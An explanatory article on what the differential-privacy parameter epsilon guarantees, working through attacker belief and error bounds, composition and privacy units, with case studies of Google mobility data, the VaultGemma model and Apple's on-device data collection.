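# What the privacy parameter epsilon means in practice, and who decides whether a value is strong or weak

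## What is epsilon, and what does it limit?

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing results computed from people's data, such as counts, tables, synthetic datasets and trained machine-learning models. A procedure meets the standard if every result it could publish is about as likely with any one person's data as without it. Epsilon (ε) sets how much those two likelihoods may differ. At ε = 0, the result cannot depend on anyone's data, so it is perfectly private but useless. As epsilon grows, the result may depend more on each person's data.

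Older ways of protecting such data have a poor record. Data holders used to strip the names from records and treat what remained as safe. But in the 1990s Latanya Sweeney identified the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts by matching them to a voter roll, and in 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov published a similar attack that matched "anonymous" Netflix ratings to the Internet Movie Database. Publishing only totals does not solve the problem either. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) gives the example of a medical database that answers two questions about large groups: how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, and how many people not named X have it. The difference between the two answers reveals whether Mr X has the trait.

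The remedy is to add randomness, which any useful procedure needs to protect every record. Without it, the procedure must give different results on some pair of datasets that differ in a single record, so an attacker who has narrowed the possibilities to those two can work out that record from the result. The oldest solution comes from survey research.

### A survey with a coin

The statistician Stanley Warner introduced randomised response in 1965 as a way to ask people about embarrassing or illegal behaviour. In the version computer scientists like to use, each respondent flips a coin in private. If it lands tails, she answers truthfully. If it lands heads, she flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is.

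Someone who did the thing answers "yes" with probability 3/4, because she tells the truth half the time and the coin flips produce a "yes" another quarter of the time. Someone who did not do it answers "yes" with probability 1/4. So a "yes" is three times as likely from the first person as from the second, and the reverse is true of a "no". The privacy guarantee is this ratio of 3, and epsilon is its natural logarithm, ln 3, or about 1.1.

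The analyst can still estimate the fraction p of respondents who did the thing. The expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2, so she doubles the share she observes and subtracts a half. If 35% say yes, her estimate is 20%.

Randomized response does not require a fair coin. The journal version of *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2016) gives a rule for any epsilon, under which a respondent reports the true answer to a yes-or-no question with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the false one otherwise. At ε = 0.1, she tells the truth 52.5% of the time, barely more often than if she answered at random. At ε = 1, she tells the truth 73% of the time. At ε = 10, she gives a false answer only about once in 22,000 times, so her report almost always reveals her true answer.

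### The definition

The conference version of that paper appeared in 2006, and it is where differential privacy starts. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith took the ratio from the coin survey and applied it to any procedure that answers questions about a dataset. They called the property "ε-indistinguishability"; Michael Schroeder suggested the name that stuck. The form now in general use is

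Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

Here M is the randomised procedure, D and D′ are neighbouring datasets, and E is a set of possible outputs. The inequality must hold for every such E and every such pair of datasets, in either order. The probabilities come only from M's random choices. The guarantee doesn't depend on any assumption about the attacker, so it holds even if he knows every other record in the dataset or obtains new information ten years later.

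Neighbouring datasets differ in one privacy unit, which is whatever counts as one record. Under one convention, one dataset has an extra record. Under a second, both have the same number of records and one record has changed. Changing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a procedure with a given epsilon under the first convention may have up to twice that epsilon under the second. The 2006 paper used the second convention and the journal version used the first. The privacy unit could be everything about a person or much less, so an epsilon is hard to interpret without knowing its unit. Dwork and Roth describe a film recommender that hides any single rating but not, say, a viewer's enthusiasm for westerns.

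Delta (δ) is an allowance for exceptions to the e^ε limit. When δ = 0 there are no exceptions, and people call the guarantee "pure" differential privacy. A positive delta lets a probability exceed the limit by up to δ, and even δ = 1/n can be too much. A procedure that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's complete record satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, yet it exposes someone every time it runs. For this reason, people usually report epsilon at a delta far below 1/n, as Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025) note in *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy*.

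Not every failure under delta is like that one. In *How to DP-fy ML*, a guide for people who train models, Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) distinguish "catastrophic" failures, which expose records, from "graceful" ones, where a somewhat looser limit still holds. The common methods that use Gaussian (bell-curve) noise fail only gracefully.

The local and central models differ in who adds the randomness. In the local model, each person randomises their own data before handing it over, as in the coin survey, so nobody needs to trust the collector. In the central model, a trusted collector holds the true data and randomises only what it publishes.

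### What accuracy costs

The simplest central method is the Laplace mechanism, also from the 2006 paper. For example, a hospital that wants to publish how many of its patients have some condition can add to the count a random number from the Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. This distribution has a sharp symmetric peak, and its height at distance x from the centre is proportional to e^(−ε|x|). Adding or removing one patient changes the true count by at most 1, which shifts the distribution of the published number by at most 1 and changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε. The mechanism therefore satisfies the definition with δ = 0.

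On average, the published count is off by 1/ε. The chance of an error larger than t/ε is e^(−t), so 95% of errors are below about 3/ε.

| ε | Largest ratio of probabilities, e^ε | Average error of one count | 95% of errors are below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

At ε = 10 the noise does little to hide the true count, because rounding the published figure to the nearest whole number gives the exact count more than 99% of the time.

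The amount of noise does not depend on the size of the dataset. An error of 10 hardly matters in a national total, but it makes the count useless for a village with twelve cases. Dwork and Roth give the example of publishing how many people in the 2010 US census had each of 10,000 first names, at ε = 1. With 95% probability, none of the 10,000 counts is off by more than about 12, in a country of over 300 million. Someone who publishes only large totals can therefore use a small epsilon and still get accurate figures, but someone who needs figures for small places or rare conditions has a strong incentive to choose a larger one.

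The local model produces much more error than the central one at the same epsilon. *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, 2011) compares the two at ε = ln 3. The coin survey's error grows with the square root of the number of respondents, while the Laplace error stays fixed. With 10,000 respondents, the standard deviation of the estimated count is about 87 people for the coins and about 1.3 for the trusted hospital. With a million respondents, it is 866 for the coins and still about 1.3 for the hospital. A local system therefore needs either very many respondents or a larger epsilon to match a central one.

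Publishing more than one number usually makes it harder to keep both ε and the error small. If each person might affect all of m counts, the plain Laplace method needs noise of scale m/ε on every count. With a hundred such counts and a total ε of 1, each count is off by 100 on average, and reducing that average error to 1 takes ε = 100. Categories that do not overlap, like the first names, need no more noise than a single count, because each person falls into only one. Some methods are also more accurate than the plain Laplace method. But every method faces some version of this tradeoff, because overly accurate answers to too many questions let an attacker reconstruct the data.

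### How releases add up

Adding noise to each answer would give little protection if an analyst could ask the same question a thousand times and average the replies. Differential privacy accounts for this with a rule called basic composition, under which, in Dwork and Roth's words, "the epsilons and the deltas add up." If one release has ε = 0.5 and a second release from the same data has ε = 1, the two together have at most ε = 1.5. The rule holds even when the analyst chooses each question after seeing the previous answers.

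The rule lets a data holder set a total epsilon, called the privacy budget, subtract each release's epsilon from it, and stop answering when none is left. Composition also applies across organisations. If two hospitals with some patients in common each publish statistics at the same epsilon, a patient of both has a guarantee of only 2ε, even if neither hospital knows about the other. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, says this complicates the choice of any value, since a person's privacy losses accumulate over a lifetime in many databases.

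Total epsilon grows only when someone uses the original data again. Once a result is out, nobody can weaken the guarantee by analyzing that result further or, as Dwork and Roth put it, "simply by sitting in a corner and thinking about the output". This is because any conclusion an analyst draws from the output corresponds to a set of outputs that would lead her to it, and the definition already covers every set of outputs. So the hospital can round its noisy counts, replace a negative count with zero, or combine the figures with information that does not come from the same raw records, all without increasing epsilon.

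Training a machine-learning model privately is a long series of such releases. The standard method, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), caps each training example's influence on each update of the model, then adds noise to the update. Training uses the data thousands of times, so adding up the epsilons of all the updates would give a total too large to be useful. Trainers instead use tighter methods of privacy accounting to calculate the epsilon and delta of the whole run. Answering questions with the finished model does not increase either value, because it only processes the output of training.

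### Harm from the findings, harm from taking part

Suppose a study run with a very small epsilon establishes that smoking causes cancer. Mary smokes, her insurer knows it, and her premiums go up. Differential privacy has not failed here. Dwork, who uses this parable in several papers, points out that Mary's premiums would have risen whether or not her data were in the study. The finding harmed her, and her taking part did not. (The finding may also help her, if it gets her to quit.)

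In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a stronger goal, that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a statistical database that they could not learn without it. Dwork's 2006 paper *Differential Privacy* proved that no useful database can meet that goal. In its example, an attacker knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. A database that gives average heights by nationality then reveals Gross's height, even if she is not in it. A data holder can instead limit the difference that a person's own record makes, which is why this kind of privacy is called "differential".

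Suppose that, without Mary's data in the study, there is a 1% chance that its results lead an insurer to turn her down. If her data is included and δ = 0, the chance is at most 1.1% at ε = 0.1 and at most 2.7% at ε = 1. At ε = 10, the definition alone would allow her rejection to become almost certain. The actual change may be tiny, but epsilon guarantees only the upper limit, which applies to any harm Mary might care about, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

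Choosing how large epsilon should be is a policy decision, not a mathematical one. The 2006 paper describes epsilon as "a parameter chosen by policy". Two years later, in *Differential Privacy: A Survey of Results*, Dwork wrote that the choice "is essentially a social question" and left it outside the paper's scope. The values she tended to have in mind were 0.01, 0.1, or in some cases ln 2 or ln 3, the last of these being the epsilon of the coin survey. She reasoned that the tolerable increase in risk depends on how likely the harm already is. If a bad event is very unlikely to begin with, people might tolerate a doubling or tripling of its probability. If the risk is already close to unacceptable, a 1% increase might be tolerable, but even the 10.5% increase that ε = 0.1 allows would be too much.

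## What can an attacker learn at a given epsilon?

Given a starting risk, epsilon determines how far that risk can rise. The arithmetic is simplest when δ = 0 and the attacker already knows every record in the dataset except one. Few real attackers know that much, but the guarantee holds even against those who do.

### What the attacker believes

Suppose a hospital publishes a noisy count of its patients with diabetes. An attacker knows whether each patient except Mary has it. From her age and weight, he estimates a 10% chance that she does. This estimate is his prior, and his estimate after he sees the count is his posterior.

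Bayes' rule connects the two, and it is easiest to use with odds, which divide the probability that something is true by the probability that it is false. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × Pr[figure | Mary has diabetes] / Pr[figure | she does not]

Because the attacker knows all the other records, the two cases correspond to two particular datasets that differ only in Mary's record. Those are neighbouring datasets, so differential privacy limits the fraction on the right. It is at most e^ε and at least e^(−ε), whatever figure the hospital publishes. The attacker's odds can therefore rise or fall by a factor of at most e^ε. In terms of probability, a prior of p can become a posterior of at most

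p·e^ε / (1 − p + p·e^ε)

In the coin survey, where e^ε is 3, a "yes" from Mary would turn odds of 1 to 9 into 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. A "no" would turn them into 1 to 27, or 3.6%.

If the attacker starts with the same 10% suspicion, it can rise to 10.9% at ε = 0.1, 23% at ε = 1, 45% at ε = 2, 86% at ε = 4, 99.2% at ε = 7 and 99.96% at ε = 10. Starting with a weaker suspicion makes little difference at the top of this range. At ε = 10, a 1% suspicion can still rise to 99.6%.

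The derivation compares two versions of Mary's record, so epsilon must cover replacing a record. If it covers only adding or removing one, the formula holds for the belief that Mary is in the data, but a belief about what her record contains could in general change by a factor of e^(2ε).

An attacker can reach these limits. Suppose 11 other patients have diabetes, so the true count is 11 or 12, and the hospital uses the Laplace mechanism at ε = 1. Any published figure of 12 or more is exactly e times as likely if Mary has diabetes as if she doesn't, so it raises the attacker's estimate of the probability that she has it to 23%. Any figure of 11 or less lowers his estimate to 3.9%. Before the figure is published, he would estimate about a 22% chance of reaching the upper limit and a 47% chance of reaching the lower one.

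### How often the attacker guesses right

Epsilon can also be interpreted in terms of an attacker's errors rather than his beliefs. In a membership inference attack, the attacker looks at the output and guesses whether Mary is in the data. His true positive rate is the probability that he guesses she is in the data when she is, and his false positive rate is the probability that he guesses this when she isn't.

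Any such attack amounts to choosing a set of outputs that trigger a flag. The definition of differential privacy covers every set of outputs, so

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate

The same reasoning applies to the outputs that do not trigger a flag, which gives a further limit:

1 − false positive rate ≤ e^ε × (1 − true positive rate)

Larry Wasserman and Shuheng Zhou published these inequalities in 2010, and Peter Kairouz, Sewoong Oh and Pramod Viswanath extended them in 2015 to guarantees with a positive delta. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022), written partly at the US Census Bureau, uses them to tabulate the best an attacker can do. At ε = 1, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of the people who are not in the dataset can correctly flag at most 2.7% of those who are. At a 10% false positive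 rate, the limit is 27%. At ε = 4, the two limits rise to 55% and 98%.

If a fair coin decides whether Mary's record goes into the data, one number can summarise the attack: how often the attacker guesses the coin correctly. Write FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the rate of missed members. The two limits above then become

e^ε × FPR + FNR ≥ 1 and FPR + e^ε × FNR ≥ 1

Suppose an attacker tries to tell which of two datasets, differing in one person's record, produced an output. Under ε-differential privacy, the attacker's false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) must satisfy FPR + e^ε·FNR ≥ 1 and e^ε·FPR + FNR ≥ 1. Adding these inequalities gives FPR + FNR ≥ 2/(1 + e^ε). If the two datasets are equally likely, the attacker's accuracy is 1 minus the average of the two error rates, so it is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 1 this limit is 73%, compared with 50% for someone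 who ignores the output. Respondents also tell the truth 73% of the time under randomised response at ε = 1, so an attacker who believes each answer reaches the limit.

The formula is the same as the belief bound with a prior of 50% because the odds rule applies to a group of people as well as to one person. Suppose the attacker tries his attack on many people, some of them in the data. Among those he flags, the ratio of members to non-members is at most e^ε times the ratio in the whole group.

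| ε | Highest belief from a 1% prior | Highest belief from a 10% prior | Highest accuracy on a 50/50 guess | Highest true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 10.9% | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 23% | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 45% | 88% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 36% | 86% | 98.2% | 55% |
| 7 | 92% | 99.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 99.96% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

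At ε = 0.1 and ε = 1, the attacker remains unsure in every column. At ε = 7 and ε = 10, the attacker could become nearly certain in every column. In between, the answer depends heavily on the column. At ε = 4, the guarantee rules out very little against an attacker who starts with even odds, but it limits one who starts at 1% to about one chance in three.

### What a changed belief can cost

A belief about a person usually harms them when someone acts on it, and sometimes the harm can be measured in money. *Differential Privacy: A Primer for a Non-Technical Audience* (Wood, Altman and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Gertrude, who is 65 and has a $100,000 life insurance policy. Her insurer thinks she has a 1% chance of dying in the next year, so it charges her 1% of $100,000, or $1,000.

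Suppose researchers invite Gertrude, who drinks coffee, to join a medical study. Even if she declines, the study might find that coffee drinkers have more strokes, and her insurer might then raise its estimate of her chance of dying within the year to 2% and her premium to $2,000. If she takes part, the study's tests will show that she has a 50% chance of dying of a stroke within the year, and an insurer that read her file might charge over $50,000.

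Suppose the researchers publish only differentially private results, with ε = 0.01. The insurer's estimate can then rise from 2% to at most 2.02%, so taking part costs Gertrude at most $20 in that year's premium. The same proportional limit applies whatever the study finds. If the results without her data had led the insurer to estimate 3%, including her data could raise her premium from $3,000 to at most $3,030. If the researchers reuse her data for a second paper at ε = 0.02, the epsilons add up to 0.03, and her premium can rise from $3,000 to at most $3,090.

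The primer's example uses a very small epsilon. Applying the odds formula to a starting probability of 2% gives a highest premium of about $5,260 at ε = 1 and $13,100 at ε = 2. At ε = 4, the highest premium is about $52,700, more than 50% of the policy's value, so the guarantee no longer rules out the premium Gertrude would pay if the insurer had read her file.

### Guessing a whole record

Whether someone has diabetes is a yes-or-no secret, the easiest kind to guess. The belief formula also applies to secrets with many possible values, which the same epsilon protects much better.

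An attacker who thinks all 10,000 values of a four-digit PIN are equally likely starts with odds of 9,999 to 1 against the right one. His belief in the right PIN can reach 0.03% at ε = 1, 0.5% at ε = 4, 9.9% at ε = 7 and 69% at ε = 10. For a number with a billion equally likely values, his belief can reach only about 0.002% at ε = 10. His belief can pass 50% only when ε exceeds the natural logarithm of the starting odds against the right value, which is 9.2 for the PIN and 20.7 for the longer number.

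The calculation also covers attackers who need only an approximate reconstruction, such as a blurred but recognisable version of a photograph. For these attackers, it replaces the prior on one exact value with the baseline, which is the probability that their best guess without seeing the published output would be close enough.

An epsilon of 10 gives almost no protection to a single yes-or-no fact, but it can still prevent an attacker from reconstructing a long record of unpredictable data. That protection may be weaker for real records, which are partly predictable. Someone who knows a patient's age, sex and town can already guess much of her file, so the baseline chance of reconstructing it may be far higher than the number of possible files suggests. The attacker may also want only one fact from the file, which he might learn at ε = 10.

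### One formula for several kinds of attack

Regulators and data holders tend to ask about specific harms, such as whether someone could pick a person out of the data, infer her illness or rebuild her record. Researchers used to calculate a separate limit for each, and the limits were often loose and did not agree with one another. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, proved that one formula covers all three:

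success ≤ 1 − f(baseline)

Here f is the procedure's trade-off curve. For each false positive rate, f gives the smallest share of members that any membership attack can miss, so 1 − f is the highest possible true positive rate. An attack's chance of success is at most the true positive rate of the best membership attack whose false positive rate equals the baseline.

The proof turns any of these attacks into a membership attack. Suppose the attacker knows every record but Mary's and uses the output to guess her diagnosis. The membership attack flags her as present in the data if his guess matches her real diagnosis. If the output came from data without Mary, he learns nothing new about her from it, so on average his guess matches no more often than the baseline. This match rate is the false positive rate. If the data included Mary, the match rate is the original attack's success rate, which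 is also the true positive rate. The trade-off curve limits the true positive rate for a given false positive rate. The same argument works when the attacker guesses the whole record or tries to write a description that fits only hers, such as "speaks Dutch, vegan, concert pianist, born March 15".

If people know only that a procedure satisfies pure ε, the unified result limits the attacker's success rate to the smaller of e^ε × baseline and 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − baseline). This limit can be looser than the odds formula. For the PIN at ε = 10, it allows a success rate of over 99.99%, while the odds formula allows 69% when epsilon covers replacing a record. The unified result is most useful when people know a procedure's whole trade-off curve, which usually lies well within the limits set by a single epsilon.

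For example, Kulynych and colleagues analysed the state-level figures from the 2020 US census, which have ε = 10.6 at δ = 10^(−10). They calculated limits on how much the figures could raise an attacker's chance of inferring something about a person, whatever the attacker's starting chance. The standard calculation from epsilon and delta gives a limit of more than 99 percentage points, an older, more careful method gives 73, and the trade-off curve gives 52. They also trained language models to classify the sentiment of text, with the extra risk of reconstruction limited to 15 percentage points. The tighter formula let them meet that limit with less noise, which raised accuracy from 52% to 70%.

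They also calculate that the census figures would raise an attacker's chance of correctly inferring a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 by less than 0.001 percentage points. This shouldn't reassure anyone who has the disease, because an attacker who guesses "no" for everybody is already right 99.99% of the time, and even publishing every diagnosis would raise his accuracy by only 0.01 points. The belief bound instead limits how confident an attacker can become about a particular person. Under a pure guarantee of ε = 10, a suspicion of 1 in 10,000 that someone has the disease could grow to 69%.

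Kulynych and colleagues warn that a data holder could also make the risk look small by choosing a baseline that assumes the attacker starts out knowing too little. They suggest using a specific baseline only where someone can justify it, and otherwise reporting the worst case over all baselines. For pure differential privacy, that worst case is (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is 5 percentage points at ε = 0.1, 46 at ε = 1 and 96 at ε = 4.

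### Why most attackers learn less

All of these numbers are upper bounds. In *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, Damien Desfontaines calls the jump from 10% to over 99% at ε = 7 "Not a great privacy guarantee", but he notes that it assumes an attacker with perfect background knowledge and unlimited computing power who targets the most vulnerable record in the dataset. Researchers' attacks on real systems usually fall well short of the upper bound, though someone may find a better attack.

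The ceiling also assumes that the procedure uses its whole privacy budget on the one thing the attacker wants to know, which few procedures do. Suppose the hospital publishes a hundred different counts at ε = 0.1 each, for a total of ε = 10. If only one of the counts depends on whether Mary has diabetes, and her other traits say nothing about it, the attacker's confidence that she has it can rise from 10% to at most 10.9%. The ceiling for ε = 10 is 99.96%, but that figure would be right only if all hundred counts depended on her diabetes, or if the hospital answered the same question a hundred times.

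Kifer and colleagues found a difference of this kind in the 2020 census's redistricting data. They considered an attacker who tries to tell two versions of a person's record apart with a false positive rate of 1%. The limit for all procedures with the same privacy budget allows him to succeed 70% of the time, but he could succeed 49% of the time against the kind of noise the Census Bureau added. That is still a high success rate for so few false positives. The same paper shows that the attacker does worse if he wants to learn only one particular trait.

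### Beliefs that change without Mary's data

The attacker in the examples so far knows everyone else's record, so he can learn only about Mary from the published count. An attacker who knows less can learn more from it, and his belief can exceed the limit in the table.

Suppose the attacker thinks that 10% of the hospital's patients have diabetes, and therefore gives Mary a 10% chance of having it. The hospital then reports, at ε = 0.1, that about 4,000 of its 10,000 patients have diabetes. He now gives Mary a 40% chance, well above the 10.9% in the table. As with the smoking study, this does not break the guarantee, because he would have reached about 40% even if the data had not included Mary's record.

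Kifer and colleagues argue against judging a release by how far it moves an attacker from his prior, because that movement can be arbitrarily large, depending on the prior, and because this measure counts every scientific discovery as a breach of privacy. They would compare his belief after the real release with his belief after an imaginary one, in which the hospital replaced Mary's record with a random draw from what he would expect of her if he had seen everyone else's records. Under pure differential privacy, the first belief is always within a factor of e^ε of the second, whatever his prior. At ε = 0.1, if the imaginary release would have led him to 40%, the real one leads him to somewhere between 36% and 44%. If the attacker already knows all the other records, the imaginary release teaches him nothing about Mary, so the comparison is again between his prior and his posterior.

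This holds even for an attacker whose beliefs are badly wrong, provided that δ = 0. Kifer and colleagues give an example of what can happen when δ is above 0. A dataset holds 100 people, all Hispanic, including a woman called Jessie. The attacker is sure that none of the other 99 is Hispanic and gives Jessie a 1% chance of being Hispanic. The number of Hispanic people is published with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 added, and the result is 101.3. The attacker thinks the true count must be 0 or 1. Either count would be extremely unlikely to produce 101.3, but 1 is astronomically more likely to do so than 0, so he becomes practically certain that Jessie is Hispanic. With Laplace noise at ε = 1, no published figure could have raised his estimate above 2.7%. He would do better to conclude that his assumptions were wrong, and Kifer and colleagues regard this as a perceived breach and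 not a real one, though Jessie could still be harmed if he acted on his belief.

### When other people's records give Mary away

Comparing the release with one that lacks Mary's data makes sense if removing her record removes what the data reveal about her specifically, but sometimes it doesn't. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical dataset about an infectious disease. If Mary was infected, she may have infected her relatives, who may have infected others. Deleting her record leaves their records in the dataset, and those are strong evidence about whether she was infected.

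Suppose Mary's household has four members, all patients at the hospital, and the attacker knows that either all of them caught the infection or none did. He thinks there is a 10% chance that they all did. An infected household raises the hospital's count by 4 instead of 1, so with Laplace noise at ε = 1 the ratio in Bayes' rule can reach e^4. His belief that Mary was infected can therefore rise to 86%, the figure for ε = 4. If the hospital had left out her record, an infected household would still have raised the count by 3, and his belief could have reached 69%.

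Whether the guarantee has failed here depends partly on what people want from it. It was meant to limit the effect of Mary's own record, and it did, since her odds of exposure are at most e times as high with her record in the data as without it. But Mary probably cares about the 86%, and someone who told her that ε = 1 limits the attacker to 23% would have misled her.

The case also shows that the best-informed attacker is not always the most dangerous. An attacker who already knows that the other three were infected learns nothing about Mary from the count, because he was certain about her before he saw it. The attacker who learns the most knows how the records depend on each other but not what they contain.

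A data holder can respond by protecting the whole household as a group. A procedure with a given ε for one record gives at most kε for a group of k, so to hold a household of four to a total of ε = 1, the hospital would set ε = 0.25 for each person and publish a count with four times as much noise. This works for small, clearly defined groups. But an epidemic may link everyone in the data, however loosely, and then, as Bai and colleagues note, the group is the entire dataset and the noise makes the results useless.

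Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala proposed a different approach, called Pufferfish. The data holder lists the secrets to protect, such as "Bob has cancer", the pairs of statements that an attacker should be unable to tell apart, and the distributions that might plausibly have produced the data, including how records depend on each other. A procedure satisfies Pufferfish with parameter ε if, for every attacker whose prior is one of these distributions, the posterior odds between two paired statements are at most e^ε times the prior odds. This applies the belief bound directly to attackers who don't know everyone else's record. Someone in Mary's position could rely on this bound at a Pufferfish epsilon of 1, as long as the listed distributions include an accurate account of how infections spread.

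The epsilons of Pufferfish guarantees do not reliably add up when procedures are repeated. Bai and colleagues construct a procedure that leaks nothing the first time and may reveal the entire dataset the second time. Suppose the secret is whether Bob has cancer. The procedure creates a decoy dataset in which the answer is the opposite of the true one, drawn at random from the distribution the attacker expects. It then publishes the real dataset and the decoy side by side, always putting the one in which Bob has cancer on the left. An attacker who sees one pair cannot tell which dataset is real, so his odds on Bob's cancer do not change and the procedure satisfies Pufferfish with ε = 0. A second run draws a new decoy but publishes the same real dataset, so the attacker can look for the dataset that appears both times.

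This example is artificial, but it shows that a small Pufferfish epsilon for each of two releases may not limit what they reveal together. Bai and colleagues prove that for the epsilons to add up, a procedure must also satisfy inequalities like those of differential privacy. They instead use ordinary differentially private methods with a smaller epsilon, and calculate how much smaller from the strength of the dependence between records. That calculation is easy for the household. For an epidemic, the data holder has to model how the disease spreads, and if the model understates the links between people, the actual epsilon will be higher than the promised one.

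## Why can the same epsilon mean different protection?

Epsilon limits how much one record can affect a result, but each organisation decides what counts as a record, what "changing" a record means, how often the privacy budget resets, where to add the noise and which steps to count towards epsilon. Two systems can therefore report the same epsilon and protect people very differently.

### One trip or a whole person

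In 2019 Aleix Bassolas and colleagues, some of them at Google, published a study of how people move around cities, using aggregated data from 300 million Google Maps users. The data gave the number of people who travelled from one area to another at least once in a given week. Google added Laplace noise to these counts and dropped any that came out below 100. The team reported ε = 0.66 and concluded that the data could improve an attacker's guess about whether someone was in the data by at most about 16% over a random guess. At ε = 0.66, an attacker who starts with a 50% chance of guessing correctly can reach at most about 66%, a gain of 16 percentage points.

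Houssiau, Rocher and de Montjoye (2022), in *On the difficulty of achieving Differential Privacy in practice*, objected that this limit holds only for someone who made a single trip. They simulated the attack on trips extracted from mobile phone records. Their attacker knows everyone else's data and some of the target's trips, and checks whether the noisy counts for those trips are a little higher than they would be without the target. With three trips, the attacker was right 70.5% of the time. One of the three researchers looked up a typical week of his own in Google Maps and found 39 trips, 32 of them different. An attacker who knew those trips could tell with 95.4% certainty that he was in the data.

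Each count gives the attacker only weak evidence, but the evidence accumulates, and so does epsilon. Houssiau and colleagues assumed that nobody makes more than 70 different trips a week. Adding the epsilons gives 70 × 0.66 = 46.2 for a person's whole week and 2,402.4 for the full year of data. Both values are too large for the guarantee to rule anything out.

In a published reply, Bassolas, Barbosa-Filho and colleagues (2022) explained that their privacy unit was whether a person went from area A to area B in a given week, and conceded that "we should have been more specific". They disputed the rest, arguing that they count a repeated trip only once, that some of the 39 trips would probably merge because their areas are grid cells of about 1.3 km², and that an attacker with perfect knowledge of everyone else is unrealistic.

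The point about repeated trips changes little, because the figure of 32 already excludes repeats. The grid cells could matter more, though the same attack would still succeed about 83% of the time against someone with only ten distinct trips. The original 16% assumed the same all-knowing attacker as the critics' calculation, so an objection to that assumption applies to both. Nobody in this exchange disputed the noise or the value 0.66, only what that value covered.

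Text raises the same problem because it is rarely sorted by person. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, trained from the start with differential privacy at ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^(−10). The privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which are words and pieces of words. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report that they cut long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. A document of 10,000 tokens therefore fills about ten units. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and repeated sequences count as separate units under the guarantee. For a short document with seven copies, the simple rule for groups gives ε = 14, with a much larger delta.

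In announcing the model on Google's research blog, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that it essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that appears in many. So the guarantee covers a home address on one page, but protects the address much less if fifty pages repeat it. Sinha and McKenna add that protecting all of a user's data together would be better wherever developers can tell which data belong to whom.

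The team also prompted VaultGemma with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples. It never produced the next 50 tokens, even approximately, whereas earlier Gemma models had reproduced some. This is good evidence that VaultGemma does not repeat its training text, but the test does not check whether the model has learned something about a person from many different pages.

Damien Desfontaines, who keeps *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, notes that even "user" can mean a device, an account or a household. Someone with a phone, a tablet and a laptop may count as three users, each with a separate guarantee.

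### Budgets that renew

In 2016, Apple began collecting data under the local model from Mac and iPhone users who agreed to it. Apple did not publish its epsilon at the time, so Tang, Korolova and colleagues extracted it from the software for *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017). They did this by decompiling the code, watching it run in a debugger and editing its configuration files to see what changed.

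They found that each record had an epsilon of 1 or 2, which is within the range that researchers usually consider. But the software could send up to 14 records a day across the four features that Apple had announced:

| Feature | ε per record | Records per day | ε per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
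| All four | | | 16 |

The allowance grew every day, and any unused part carried over. Someone who typed no emoji for 20 days and then typed 20 of them, in ten languages, could have ten sent that day and ten the next. Nothing capped the total over the life of the device. Macs never used the whole allowance because the feature for links into apps did not yet work there, so their real maximum was an epsilon of 6 a day. It was 14 on the iPhone version that Tang and colleagues examined. They found that the daily maximum had risen by at least 29 in a test version of the next iPhone software.

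Apple's Differential Privacy Team published its own epsilon values in a 2017 paper, *Learning with Privacy at Scale*. To discover new words, a phone sends two noisy reports about each word. One describes the whole word, at ε = 2. The other describes a two-letter fragment of it, at ε = 6, to help Apple's server piece together words it has never seen. The total is 8 per word. Apple's *Differential Privacy Technical Overview* limits users to two such contributions a day, which makes 16 a day, the value in Desfontaines's list. (Tang and colleagues' 16 for four features is a coincidence.) Simply adding the daily values gives 480 over 30 days. However, the overview also gives the epsilon of each contribution as 4, which would make 8 a day and 240 over 30 days, and Apple's documents do not resolve the difference.

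Apple says its guarantee covers an event, such as typing one emoji. According to Apple's online summary of the paper, phones send no device identifiers, and the server discards IP addresses immediately, separates the records by purpose, and shuffles them, so that Apple cannot tell whether two records came from the same person. Apple also calls its epsilon values "consistent with" those researchers have proposed.

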